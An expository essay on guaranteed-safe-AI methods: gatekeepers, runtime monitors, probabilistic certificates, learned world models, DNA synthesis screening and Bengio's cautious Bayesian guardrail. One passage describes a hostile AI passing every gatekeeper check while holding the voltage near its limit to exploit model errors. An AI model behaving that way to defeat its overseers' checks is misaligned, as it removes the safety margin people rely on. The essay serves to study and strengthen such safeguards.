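Suppose that w can reach 1.2, for instance when a cloud moves off all the solar panels at once. The proof is still valid, because it applies only if w never exceeds 0.5. But at x = 4, the gatekeeper accepts u = 1.3, and the deviation can reach 5.7. The backup can also fail. It can let a deviation of 5 grow to 5.2, and if w stays at 1.2, the voltage goes over the limit within nine minutes even from a deviation of zero.

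A runtime monitor can catch some of these errors. After each minute, it calculates the disturbance by subtracting 0.8x and u from the new deviation. If it finds a disturbance of 0.7 while the voltage is close to normal, the model is wrong but no harm has been done. The gatekeeper can then assume disturbances of up to 1 while engineers look for the cause. Leaving the batteries alone is still a safe backup under that assumption, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5.

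The monitor does not help if the first unexpected disturbance is large and arrives when the voltage is already near the limit. By the time the monitor has calculated a disturbance of 1.2, the deviation is 5.7.

The monitor can also miss a faulty sensor. If the sensor reads 1 too low, a true deviation of 5 appears as 4. The gatekeeper then accepts u = 1.3, and with a disturbance of 0.5 the true deviation rises to 5.8. The sensor reads 4.8, so the monitor calculates a disturbance of 0.3. This is well within the range the model allows, so the monitor raises no alarm. A second sensor of a different type would probably reveal the fault.

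Errors in the model are more dangerous when the AI has bad intentions. An ordinary controller would keep the voltage near normal most of the time, where a disturbance of 1.2 does no damage. A hostile one could pass every check while holding the voltage as close to the limit as the gatekeeper allows, then wait for a clearing cloud to cause such a disturbance. The gatekeeper therefore makes the AI's motives irrelevant only as long as the model is right. A hostile AI can remove the safety margin that normally protects engineers from their own mistakes, though they can restore some of it by making the gatekeeper stricter than the proof requires.

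### Limiting the chance of failure

Sometimes no useful hard limit exists, because extreme events are possible but rare. Engineers can then use a supermartingale certificate, the probabilistic counterpart of a barrier certificate. This is a function that assigns a non-negative number to every state of the system, and the number is at least 1 in every unsafe state. From any safe state, the average of its next value is no higher than its present value. If the number starts at 0.01, the chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most 1 per cent.

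To see why, suppose a gambler starts with one penny, plays only games that are fair or worse, cannot go into debt, and stops on reaching a pound. If the chance of reaching a pound were 2 per cent, the gambler would finish with at least two pence on average. But such games cannot raise the average above the starting penny, so the chance is at most 1 per cent, however long the gambler plays.

For a more practical example, take a refrigerated store with room for nine pallets of vaccine, where a tenth would have to stand in the warm. Each hour, the number of pallets rises by one with probability 1/3 and otherwise falls by one. A possible certificate gives the state with k pallets the value 2^(k − 10), which is 1 for ten pallets. An arrival doubles the value and a departure halves it, so the average next value is

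1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1 times the present one.

With three pallets in the store, the value is 1/128.

The certificate fails in one state. An empty store cannot lose a pallet, so its value rises on average, by 1/3072 an hour. A guarantee for all time is in fact impossible here, since ten arrivals in a row will happen eventually. But a guarantee for a limited period needs only a small correction, which is to add the largest average rise for every hour:

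P(a tenth pallet within n hours) ≤ 1/128 + n/3072.

This limits the risk to at most 1.6 per cent for one day and 6.3 per cent for a week. After 127 days the bound reaches 100 per cent and is useless, so a one-day permission is sensible. If the store has three pallets or fewer the next morning, the gatekeeper can renew the permission with the same 1.6 per cent bound, though the daily risks still add up. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) also derives lower bounds on the chance that a system reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state.

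A certificate like this depends on the probabilities it assumes. If the true chance of an arrival may be as high as 40 per cent, the certificate must use 1.5 instead of 2, and the bound for one day rises from 1.6 to 14 per cent.

Wrong probabilities are also harder to detect than wrong limits. A single disturbance of 0.7 refutes the claim that none exceeds 0.5, but testing a claimed probability of one in three takes many hours of records. A monitor would need about 320 hours to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the true figure is 40 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of false alarm. The store would therefore run on a wrong bound for nearly two weeks. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers this kind of monitoring.

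### Certificates that a neural network learns

Nobody can write a suitable function by hand for a complicated machine, but a neural network can learn one. One program, the learner, proposes a function. A second, the verifier, searches for any state in which the function breaks a condition. If it finds one, the learner trains on that example and tries again. For the vaccine store, the learner might first propose powers of 3. The verifier would find that with five pallets, the value rises by 22 per cent on average. Powers of 1.5 would pass, but would give a looser bound than powers of 2. Nobody has to trust the learner, because the guarantee depends only on the verifier's final check.

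Learners often train the controller and its certificate together, which is easier because each can adapt to the other. A regulator usually can't do this, since the manufacturer delivers a finished controller. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) therefore looks for certificates for controllers that can't be changed. It searches for a forward-invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the set contains no forbidden states, the controller is safe from any starting point within it. Under the street's backup controller, the deviations from −5 to 5 form such a set.

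Dalrymple's programme has funded theoretical work on certificates, including Mirco Giacobbe's project at Birmingham on supermartingales and Alessandro Abate's at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents. The methods still have serious limits. According to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, methods that build verification into training need an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, need full knowledge of the system's dynamics, or do not scale to large problems.

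Verification has worked on larger systems when the property being checked is simpler. Grid operators regularly calculate the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading equipment, and a neural network can learn to predict the answer. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) verified such networks for grids of up to 793 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Feeding the verifier's results back into training reduced the worst possible violation of the grid's limits by a factor of ten to a hundred.

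The proof limits how large violations can be, but some remain possible. It also covers only one moment at a time. The paper leaves for future work the limits that link one moment to the next, such as how fast a generator can change its output. These networks would need a gatekeeper before anyone let them run a grid.

Proofs about neural networks tend to overestimate the worst case. Consider a toy network with two inputs, a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 3. The first neuron outputs 2a − b, or zero if that is negative, and the second subtracts 2a from the result. The output can never exceed 0. A verifier that treats each neuron separately adds the first neuron's maximum, 4, to the maximum of −2a, which is −2, and gets a limit of 2. But the first neuron reaches 4 only when a is 2, and −2a is then −4. The 793-bus study used a better method, which tracks how each neuron's limits depend on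 the inputs and gives a limit of 0.4 for the toy network. Small errors like this can grow from layer to layer.

### Whether anyone has to verify the weights

Partly for this reason, critics object that proofs about the weights of a large AI model are out of reach. The reply is that only the outputs need checking, and this works well for the street's batteries. Even if the AI had a trillion weights, the gatekeeper would only have to check that 0.8x + u lies between −4.5 and 4.5.

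It works less well when the output is a complicated controller that has to run without a gatekeeper, for instance because its decisions come too fast to check one by one. Someone then has to verify the controller before use. It may be much smaller than the model that designed it, but if it is a neural network, verifying it runs into the same difficulties as in the 793-bus study.

Checking outputs also protects only what the specification covers. The AI could swing the voltage from 4.5 to −4.5 and back every other minute if the batteries were large enough. Every swing would stay within the limit, but the batteries would soon wear out. A limit on how fast the voltage may change would prevent this, but the people writing the specification have to anticipate the problem.

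### The lander and the self-driving car

The main objection to all these methods is that they prove things about models rather than the physical systems in which accidents happen. Dickson again uses the example of the Perseverance Mars lander and its verified software. A short circuit or a defective transistor could still have made the software fail, and no proof covered the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. If software accounted for a fifth of that risk, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

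Dickson's second example is the self-driving car. No manufacturer sells one with a proof that it will not crash, even though heavy investment and the risk to lives make these cars likely candidates for formal guarantees. Developers do use formal verification, but they verify properties of the models inside the car, which only roughly approximate the street.

Ammann accepts that the guarantees apply to models. Her first answer is to make the model a sound over-approximation. The street's engineers, for example, could have assumed larger disturbances from the start. The table shows what they would have given up by doing so when the deviation is 4.

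| Largest disturbance assumed | Values of u that the gatekeeper accepts | Backup that is still safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.7 to 1.3 | Leave the batteries alone |
| 1.0 | −7.2 to 0.8 | Leave the batteries alone |
| 1.2 | −7.0 to 0.6 | Push the voltage back towards normal |
| 5.0 | −3.2 only | Cancel the whole deviation |

Allowing for disturbances of up to 1.2 would have prevented the failure described earlier, but the AI could then push the voltage up less than half as hard, and the backup would need working batteries. With a limit of 5, only one action is safe, so the AI would have nothing to decide. The best limit lies between these two, and engineers can find it by measurement because the physics of a street's wiring changes little from year to year.

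Guaranteeing safety reduces performance more for cars. Suppose a pedestrian may step out from between parked cars 5 metres ahead. The brakes in the motorway example take effect after half a second and slow the car by 6 metres per second squared, so the car can stop in time only if it is driving at 19 kilometres an hour or less. If the pedestrian may appear 2 metres ahead, the limit is 10 kilometres an hour. A car that drove that slowly past every row of parked cars would be safe, but few people would buy it. Designers could assume instead that pedestrians never step out without warning. The car could then drive normally, but the guarantee would no longer cover one of the most worrying kinds of accident.

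Ammann's second answer is monitoring. Her example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play entirely in simulation. Its designers found the bat's soft rubber hardest to model, so they simulated it as three springs. Nobody proved how far the springs differ from real rubber, but the robot beats most human players. A monitor could compare the ball's actual path with the predicted one and switch to a simpler controller if the two diverged.

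The case for monitoring is convincing when a robot's mistake only loses it a point in a game. Monitoring also suits models that become inaccurate gradually, for example as brakes wear out. It is much less useful in a car travelling at 30 metres per second if the monitor needs half a second to recognise a hazard, because the car covers 15 metres in that time. Monitoring would have done little for a lander minutes from the surface of Mars, which could not stop and wait for engineers to correct the model.

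Together, the two answers recover most of the guarantee for equipment that has stable, well-measured physics and can quickly reach a safe state. Much of a power grid fits this description, as does following a lorry on a motorway. The answers recover far less in a busy street, where a cautious model rules out normal driving and a monitor may detect an unexpected event too late. Dickson is therefore right about some of the most important cases, but wrong to conclude that no strong guarantee about physical behaviour is possible. Ammann concedes that the systems people verify today are simpler than the ones she has in mind and take a great deal of labour to verify, but she expects AI to reduce that labour.

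### World models that the AI learns from data

One way to reduce it is to have AI learn the world model from observations instead of asking experts to write it. A learned model can be very accurate on average and still be a bad basis for a safety proof. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, explain that a planner tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model correctly predicts the results of 99.9 per cent of possible actions, and a planner considers 5,000 of them. The model will be wrong about roughly five. If it wrongly predicts an excellent result for one of those, the planner will choose that action.

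A learned model may also omit information that matters for safety. Some models learn only what helps them predict rewards, so they may not distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one if both lead to the same rewards. A gatekeeper should therefore have its own model, because if the AI uses one model both to choose its actions and to judge whether they are safe, the same mistake can affect the choice and the judgment.

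In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Florent Delgrange wants agents to stop relying on a learned model wherever they have too little experience of the real environment. His example is a warehouse delivery robot that has learned its way around the main corridor and notices a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark that route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

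A stricter method, called safe policy improvement, keeps every model that is consistent with the data. It accepts a new way of acting only if it is an improvement under all of them. After 100 hours of records from the vaccine store, the chance of an arrival might be anywhere from about 24 to 43 per cent, so a new way of running the store would have to work across that whole range. After 10,000 hours the range would shrink to between 32 and 34 per cent, and the method could allow much more. (Bengio's proposal, which a later section covers, gives each possible model a probability instead.)

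Delgrange acknowledges that safe policy improvement needs a lot of data and works mainly for problems small enough to list every state. Collecting the data may also be dangerous, since the robot can learn about the forklifts only by going near them or by watching someone else do it. He suggests that language models could help by writing world models as short programs, which existing tools can verify and people can read. Such programs are closer to Dalrymple's original plan than a neural network model is, but they still need testing against the real warehouse.

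### What ARIA's application teams built

ARIA wanted its physical-application teams to spend their first phase finding out what customers need, collecting data and designing tests. The teams could have provided the first tests of these methods in industry, but were unlikely to do so before the second phase, which Dalrymple's programme then dropped.

**Energy.** The most detailed results come from SAGEflex, an Oxford project that studied how AI could coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries in homes. It ran from February 2025 to May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that grid companies avoid the most promising AI methods for this because those methods lack safety guarantees. The team planned a set of test problems and a software platform, which it would then extend to work with ARIA's gatekeeper.

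The project's main published result is a training method, described in *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026). The researchers simulated 1,000 homes on a standard test grid with 123 buses. Each home had a battery, a heat pump or a small generator, controlled by its own small neural network. Every 15 minutes, each neural network used eight local measurements to choose an action, without communicating with the others. During training, the researchers calculated the physics of the whole grid and how each home's action affected any violation of the voltage limits, then used the results to adjust the neural networks. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation. In a test on 31 later days, the homes' costs were about 12 per cent lower than with a simple fixed rule.

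The voltage limits were 5 per cent, as on the imaginary street. On one test day, neural networks trained only on electricity prices let the voltage rise to 8.6 per cent above nominal. GradMAP's full training lowered the peak to 5.95 per cent, which cut the excess over the limit by about three quarters, but the day's cost rose from $4,452 to $4,724. The power network has three phases, or separate sets of wires, and all three still exceeded the limit, including one that had stayed within it when the neural networks were trained only on prices.

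GradMAP is good engineering, but it is not yet guaranteed safe AI, because it penalises violations during training without proving that they cannot happen. It would also be hard to add a gatekeeper without losing one of the method's main advantages. A gatekeeper in each home would have no information about what the other 999 were doing, and if it were designed for the worst case, it would block almost every action. A central gatekeeper could check all the actions together, but the homes would then need the constant communication that the design avoids. As a compromise, the grid operator could give each home a fixed allowance, small enough that no combination of permitted actions could break the limits. Homes would lose some of their savings, because they could not use a neighbour's spare allowance.

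A team at the University of York received £460,000 to study how large AI models could drive cars in simulated environments. In the project, called SAFER-ADS, the team started from methods for assuring narrow components, such as a program that classifies objects, and asked whether these methods extend to AI that does much more of the driving. The university's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) describes these aims but reports no measurements.

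The team also planned a safety case that would fit existing car standards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It can include test results and expert judgement as well as proofs, so it can cover the parts of a busy street that no sound model describes. It usually doesn't yield a single proven bound, but regulators already know how to assess safety cases.

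HASH's team worked on supply chains for medicines. Besides the interviews and mathematical models described earlier, HASH produced artificial supply-chain data for experiments, and it is working with ARIA on pilot projects. Ink & Switch, a software research laboratory, cites HASH's estimates that Europe wastes €4 billion worth of vaccines a year through refrigeration failures, and that wrong temperatures cost the pharmaceutical industry more than $35 billion a year worldwide. These figures measure the possible benefit, not what the team's models have achieved.

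Ink & Switch describes a pandemic in which demand for a vaccine surges, a factory is short of staff and refrigerated transport is scarce. Planners have to decide which sites make which medicines and where each shipment goes, and a choice that makes sense locally can cause a shortage several stages later.

The methods in this section suit keeping the doses cold much better than they suit the rest of the problem. The temperature inside a refrigerated container follows well-understood physics, a sensor can monitor it, and a second cooling unit can serve as the backup. Which region should get the last doses depends on how doctors, patients and governments will behave, and the effects of that decision may take weeks to appear. Human planners could take over from the AI at any time, but by then the doses might already be in the wrong country.

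## Screening DNA synthesis orders

Engineers could write the limits for the equipment in the previous section as numbers, such as a voltage or a temperature, but a machine that makes DNA has no such obvious limit. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI have proposed several limits, and whether anyone can prove that the machine stays within its limit depends on which one is chosen.

Biologists write DNA sequences in an alphabet of four letters. A laboratory that needs a particular sequence, perhaps for a vaccine, can order it from a specialist company or make it on a benchtop machine. The same technology could help someone make a dangerous virus, and many experts worry that AI will make this easier. Careful suppliers therefore screen orders by checking the sequence and the customer before making anything. In GS AI terms, screening is a gatekeeper between the request and the synthesis of the DNA.

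### A list, a resemblance or a harm

The debate runs together three promises that this gatekeeper could make. An office printer that must not print dangerous text is a useful comparison.

The most modest promise concerns a fixed list:

if the machine makes a sequence, that sequence is not on the list.

For the printer, this might mean never printing the word "bomb". The world model only has to describe the machine, including how a request reaches the chemistry and whether the chemistry makes what the software specified. It contains no biology. Comparing two strings is among the simplest things a program can do, so the methods used to verify seL4 could readily produce a proof. The proof would assume that nobody has opened the machine and bypassed the software, a problem the later section on tamper-evident hardware discusses.

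Steve Omohundro prefers a list of approved sequences to a list of banned ones. A biosafety board would sign safe sequences with a cryptographic key, and the machine would make nothing without a valid signature. This is about as easy to prove and much safer, because it also blocks hazards that nobody has thought of. But there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of just 100 letters, so no board could approve all the harmless ones in advance, and researchers would have to wait whenever they needed a new one. The proof would cover only the signature check, and people would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

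A more ambitious promise concerns resemblance:

if the machine makes a sequence, it differs from every listed hazard by more than a set amount.

Engineers can also prove that a synthesis machine refuses every sequence that differs only slightly from a listed one, once they have defined "differs" as a calculation on the letters. This proof needs no biology. However, a printer that refuses every word within one letter of "bomb" also refuses "comb" and "tomb", and it still prints "explosive". Similar DNA sequences can likewise do different things in the body, and dissimilar ones can do the same thing. The proof therefore protects people only to the extent that dangerous sequences resemble listed ones, which no proof about the machine can establish.

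The most ambitious promise concerns harm:

if the machine makes a sequence, nobody comes to harm from it.

A proof that synthesised DNA will cause no harm needs a world model that includes what the DNA does inside a body, whom it reaches and what people do with it. A synthesis machine cannot determine from the sequence alone whether the buyer wants it for research or for an attack. Such a proof is conceivable only if somebody first narrows "harm" to particular biological effects, and even then it needs a sound model of those effects.

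### What the two papers promised

In a 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro discuss terrorists who use AI to design a virus. In the safer world they propose, AI for biochemical design "would not synthesize designs unless they were provably safe for humans", which clearly promises proof that the designs are harmless. The same sentence adds that "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety", but it is less clear what that proof would have to show. Omohundro has since written that he and Tegmark never meant a system that works out which sequences are safe, and that they assumed a list of approved ones. A list is more practical, but the 2023 passage doesn't mention one, and critics could not have guessed it. In the same paper, they accept that nobody can yet formally specify "Don't harm humans", and argue that provable safety can begin with easier targets such as cybersecurity.

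Dalrymple and colleagues make two different promises in their position paper. They first count "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easier applications, which need no complex specification or world model. This promise covers only the pathogens on a list, or also sequences that resemble them if "certain pathogens" includes natural variants. The second promise, in a later worked example, is about the probability of harm. The gatekeeper would reject every sequence that "could be used in the production of pathogens, toxic chemicals, or other substances" that damage health, and an AI system would verify for each sequence "whether its risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound".

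The worked example also requires the gatekeeper to accept sequences that could benefit human health. Many sequences could both harm and benefit health, since a vaccine researcher may need part of the virus the vaccine targets. Taken literally, the specification requires the gatekeeper to reject and accept the same order, so no gatekeeper can satisfy it. A rulebook that ranks its rules, as in the paper's example for self-driving cars, could resolve this conflict, but somebody would have to decide how much medical research to give up for how much safety.

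These two promises explain a dispute about Andrew Dickson's essay. A commenter complained that Dickson had attacked the idea of proving arbitrary DNA safe, when the position paper proposed only to block certain pathogens. The commenter described the low-hanging fruit correctly, but Dickson was quoting the worked example, which makes the broader promise.

### The case against proving harmlessness

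Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus will affect someone would require simulating the virus and the person's whole body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and two years contain 52,560 periods of 20 minutes. Simulating a body for two years would therefore take about two billion billion times as much work, even if human cells were as simple as the simulated one.

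The simulation would also need data about the body's initial state. Dickson notes that a project at Google took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this problem in a footnote, writing that even a perfect model of physics could not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on the state of human cells, which scientists have to infer from observations. Dickson objects that they do not explain how to infer it.

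In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro, saying that their proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He says that biologists have not identified about 40 per cent of the RNA in humans, and that the calculations would require quantum chemistry.

Both critics are right about the promise they attack, but their objections don't apply to a fixed list or a signature, which a machine can check without any model of the body. It is harder to tell whether some promise in between would protect people from unknown hazards without requiring biological modelling that is impossible.

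### Ammann's cell-entry test

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a test for whether a virus can infect people. A virus enters a cell using proteins that interact with proteins on the cell's surface. The test would pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether each pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus cannot infect a person. The test doesn't require predicting how ill a person would become, so the model needs to cover only a tiny patch of cell surface instead of a whole body.

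This is a sound over-approximation because it treats every virus that can enter human cells as dangerous, although some are harmless. Ammann accepts that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies, which use modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells.

The test is a good answer to Dickson's demand for a simulated body. To give a guarantee, it would need to calculate, for every pair, an upper limit that the real interaction never exceeds. The gatekeeper would accept a virus only if all the limits were low enough to exclude entry.

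Current methods do not provide such limits. The leading programs for predicting how proteins fit together are neural networks trained on known structures. They give a best guess with a confidence score, but the guess can be wrong even when the score is high. These predictions are weaker than even the convergent estimates that GS AI allows, because running a trained network for longer does not make its predictions more accurate. Simulations of molecular physics can improve with more computing, but they usually rely on approximate forces, and nobody has a general proof of how far wrong those approximations can be. Hatfield-Dodds's remark about quantum chemistry still applies to these simulations.

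A team could try to make up for doubtful predictions by refusing every pair that looks at all suspicious. Some made-up numbers show why this is difficult. Suppose that human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein and that the predictor wrongly flags one harmless pair in 1,000. A harmless protein has to pass all 3,000 comparisons. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

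The gatekeeper would refuse about 95 per cent of harmless proteins. To accept 99 per cent of them, it could wrongly flag no more than about one pair in 300,000. A predictor that flags so few pairs will probably miss more of the harmful proteins.

Laboratory tests could measure how many dangerous orders screening misses, but the result would hold only for cases like the ones tested, as with test miles for self-driving cars. AI-designed proteins may be quite unlike those cases.

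The test also covers only viral infection of human cells. A toxin can poison someone without any virus entering a cell, and some bacteria make people ill from outside their cells. Diseases of crops and livestock can do great damage without infecting people. Dickson adds that someone could use DNA to alter human cells directly. Viruses also evolve, so a proof about today's sequence may not hold for its descendants. Separate tests might cover some of these harms, but each would need its own world model, and no collection of tests would prove that every harm had been covered. An error-free version of Ammann's test would therefore prove much more than a fixed list can, but it would still fall far short of showing that a sequence is "provably safe for humans".

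Ammann presents the test as the first stage of a larger plan. Because the test alone would block many useful sequences, researchers would look for an antibody to neutralise each potentially dangerous protein, and the gatekeeper would refuse only the fragments for which no antibody could work. A database would store the antibody designs, clinics could make the antibodies on the spot, and a monitoring network would look for the dangerous proteins by sequencing genetic material in environmental samples. Ammann calls the result a "civilisational immune system" and says it is beyond current capabilities.

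This plan would give researchers more freedom. With the cell-entry test alone, safety depends on the machine refusing dangerous orders. The larger plan may let the machine make a dangerous fragment because a remedy exists, so safety also depends on detecting an outbreak early and treating people in time. Those steps involve hospitals, factories and human behaviour, which Ammann elsewhere considers poorly suited to formal guarantees. The plan could still be an excellent defence against pandemics, including natural ones.

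### How well screening works

Existing screening is much closer to the promise about resemblance than to the other two, because suppliers compare orders with databases of known hazards and people judge doubtful cases.

AI has made resemblance a less reliable guide to danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, warns in *Innovation Enables Responsibility* that people can use biological AI tools to evade screening. The article presents SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A watermark could help a supplier trace where a design came from, but it doesn't show whether the design is dangerous, so it can only supplement sequence screening.

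Even the targets that specialists set for screening fall short of a guarantee. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90 per cent of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. A guarantee that nobody can buy a listed sequence has to hold for every supplier. Even if the industry met these targets, some suppliers would still not screen fully or would miss dangerous sequences.

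### What regulators require

American screening policy has changed several times. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, revised it in 2023 and then made screening a condition of research funding. The resulting April 2024 framework limited where recipients of federal life-sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

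The abandoned framework would have changed the specification. It initially covered sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the government planned to expand it in October 2026 to include other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even those from unregulated organisms. Screening would then have depended more on what a sequence does and less on what it resembles, but it would still have covered only the effects that scientists already knew about.

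GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists and former White House officials called in June 2026 for mandatory screening and record-keeping. On 5 November, the US government published a new national policy. According to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report that draws on the journal *Science*, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen orders for risky sequences. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, by October 2027.

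Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that moving from voluntary screening to verified screening was real progress, but he doubts that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must implement much of the policy, will get enough money to do so. The policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, though it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. It applies only to researchers with federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can extend the rules to everyone else and that the legislative text to do so already exists.

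*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes how Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on rules. Hopkins expects that American requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers.

These American rules regulate the screening process and do not require proof that a sequence is harmless. Part of the process concerns the customer, because the same sequence can be safe with a vaccine laboratory and dangerous with someone else. Formal verification could still make the process more trustworthy. A manufacturer could prove that its machine never starts synthesis before the check has finished, that the check uses the current database, and that the machine keeps a complete record. These are properties of software, so engineers can prove them without solving any biology. The 2024 framework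 already called for benchtop machines to screen each sequence "in a verifiable manner" before making it.

GS AI is supposed to let outsiders inspect the specification behind such a proof, but publishing a complete description of what the machine blocks could also help an attacker. This problem does not arise for a power grid. Monrad and colleagues want policies to preserve some uncertainty about which providers might let a dangerous order through. Ammann suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could show, without revealing sensitive information, that a sequence has not been flagged as dangerous. A regulator could then confirm that a supplier had run the approved check on every order while the list of hazards stayed secret, though the public would still have to trust the experts who wrote the list.

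## Bengio's Scientist AI as a probabilistic safeguard

Nobody can yet write down a single world model of biology, or of many other fields, that is certain to include everything that can happen. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposes a safeguard that does not need one. In his scheme, an AI system considers many possible explanations of the data and learns how probable each one is. A gatekeeper, which Bengio calls a guardrail, uses these probabilities to estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

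### Two theories about a reactor

Suppose an AI system runs a reactor in a chemical plant and proposes to raise the temperature. The engineers have two theories about the mixture inside. According to the stable theory, the mixture is harmless and its temperature never jumps unexpectedly. According to the runaway theory, it contains an impurity that makes the temperature jump in a quarter of all runs and could cause an explosion if the reactor gets hotter. The engineers give each theory a probability of 0.5, then observe ten runs without a jump.

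To update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, they multiply each one by the probability that the theory gave to what they observed:

stable theory: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

runaway theory: 0.5 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

They then divide both results by their sum, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The stable theory ends up at about 0.95 and the runaway theory at about 0.05.

Now suppose that raising the temperature causes an accident with probability 0.001 if the stable theory is true, and 0.4 if the runaway theory is true. The weighted average is

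0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 ≈ 0.021.

A gatekeeper with a threshold of 3 per cent would approve the action based on the 2.1 per cent estimate. But the risk is either far below the threshold or far above it, depending on which theory is correct.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare such theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its predictions, the majority can outvote the member who is right. Following the most pessimistic member avoids this, but then one member with a far-fetched theory could block every action. They propose following the most pessimistic member whose theory is still reasonably plausible.

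### The cautious rule and why it works

The cautious rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The gatekeeper then uses the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. With α at 0.04, the runaway theory stays in, because 0.05 is more than 0.04 × (0.95 + 0.05). The gatekeeper uses its risk of 0.4 and blocks the action. With α at 0.1, the runaway theory drops out and the gatekeeper approves the action at a risk of 0.001.

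Bengio and his co-authors prove that if

α < δ × (the true theory's starting probability),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is never higher than the figure the gatekeeper uses, at any time and for any action. The list of theories may be infinite, as long as somebody could number them one by one, but it must include the true theory with a starting probability above zero. The data need not be independent, so the AI's own actions may influence what it observes. In the plant, each theory started at 0.5, so an α of 0.04 gives a bound that holds with a probability of at least 92 per cent.

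The proof shows that data are unlikely to make the true theory look very implausible. Suppose that the runaway theory is true. Its starting probability is 1/2, and the inverse of that is 2. The next run has a 3/4 chance of passing without a jump, which would lower the theory's probability to 3/7, and a 1/4 chance of a jump, which would raise it to 1. The average of the inverse after the run is

3/4 × 7/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 2,

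the same as before. The inverse therefore behaves like the money of the gambler described earlier, and the chance that it ever grows tenfold is at most one in ten. A true runaway theory thus has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever falling to 0.05. (The actual chance of its falling that low is about 4 per cent, because it would take eleven quiet runs in a row.) As long as the true theory's probability stays above α, the rule keeps it, and the highest risk on the list cannot be lower than the true one.

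A simpler version applies when the observations are independent and all come from the same source. The gatekeeper multiplies each theory's probability by the risk it predicts and follows the theory with the largest product. In the plant, that is again the runaway theory, at 0.02 against about 0.001. Given enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one. From then on, the gatekeeper would not choose a theory that predicted less risk than the true one, because its product would be smaller. But the theorem does not establish how much data is enough, and the engineers could not tell whether they had enough.

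### What caution costs

If the engineers' probabilities are right, the average is still the right figure for estimating the number of accidents. Over 1,000 decisions like this one, a gatekeeper that used the average would approve every action and allow about 21 accidents. The cautious gatekeeper would prevent those accidents but also refuse about 979 harmless actions. That much caution is probably justified if an accident means an explosion, but it isn't if an accident means a spoiled batch.

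The cautious rule is strict only where the theories disagree. If replacing a valve has a 2.1 per cent chance of causing an accident under both theories, it is exactly as dangerous over many decisions as raising the temperature. Yet the rule allows it, because the risk does not exceed 3 per cent under any plausible theory. This is somewhat reasonable, because more observations can settle a disagreement between theories but cannot remove a risk on which they agree.

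In the plant, two more quiet runs would lower the probability of the runaway theory to 0.03, and with α at 0.04 the gatekeeper would then approve the higher temperature. For greater confidence, such as a bound that holds with a probability of 99.2 per cent, α has to be 0.004, and the engineers would need ten more quiet runs.

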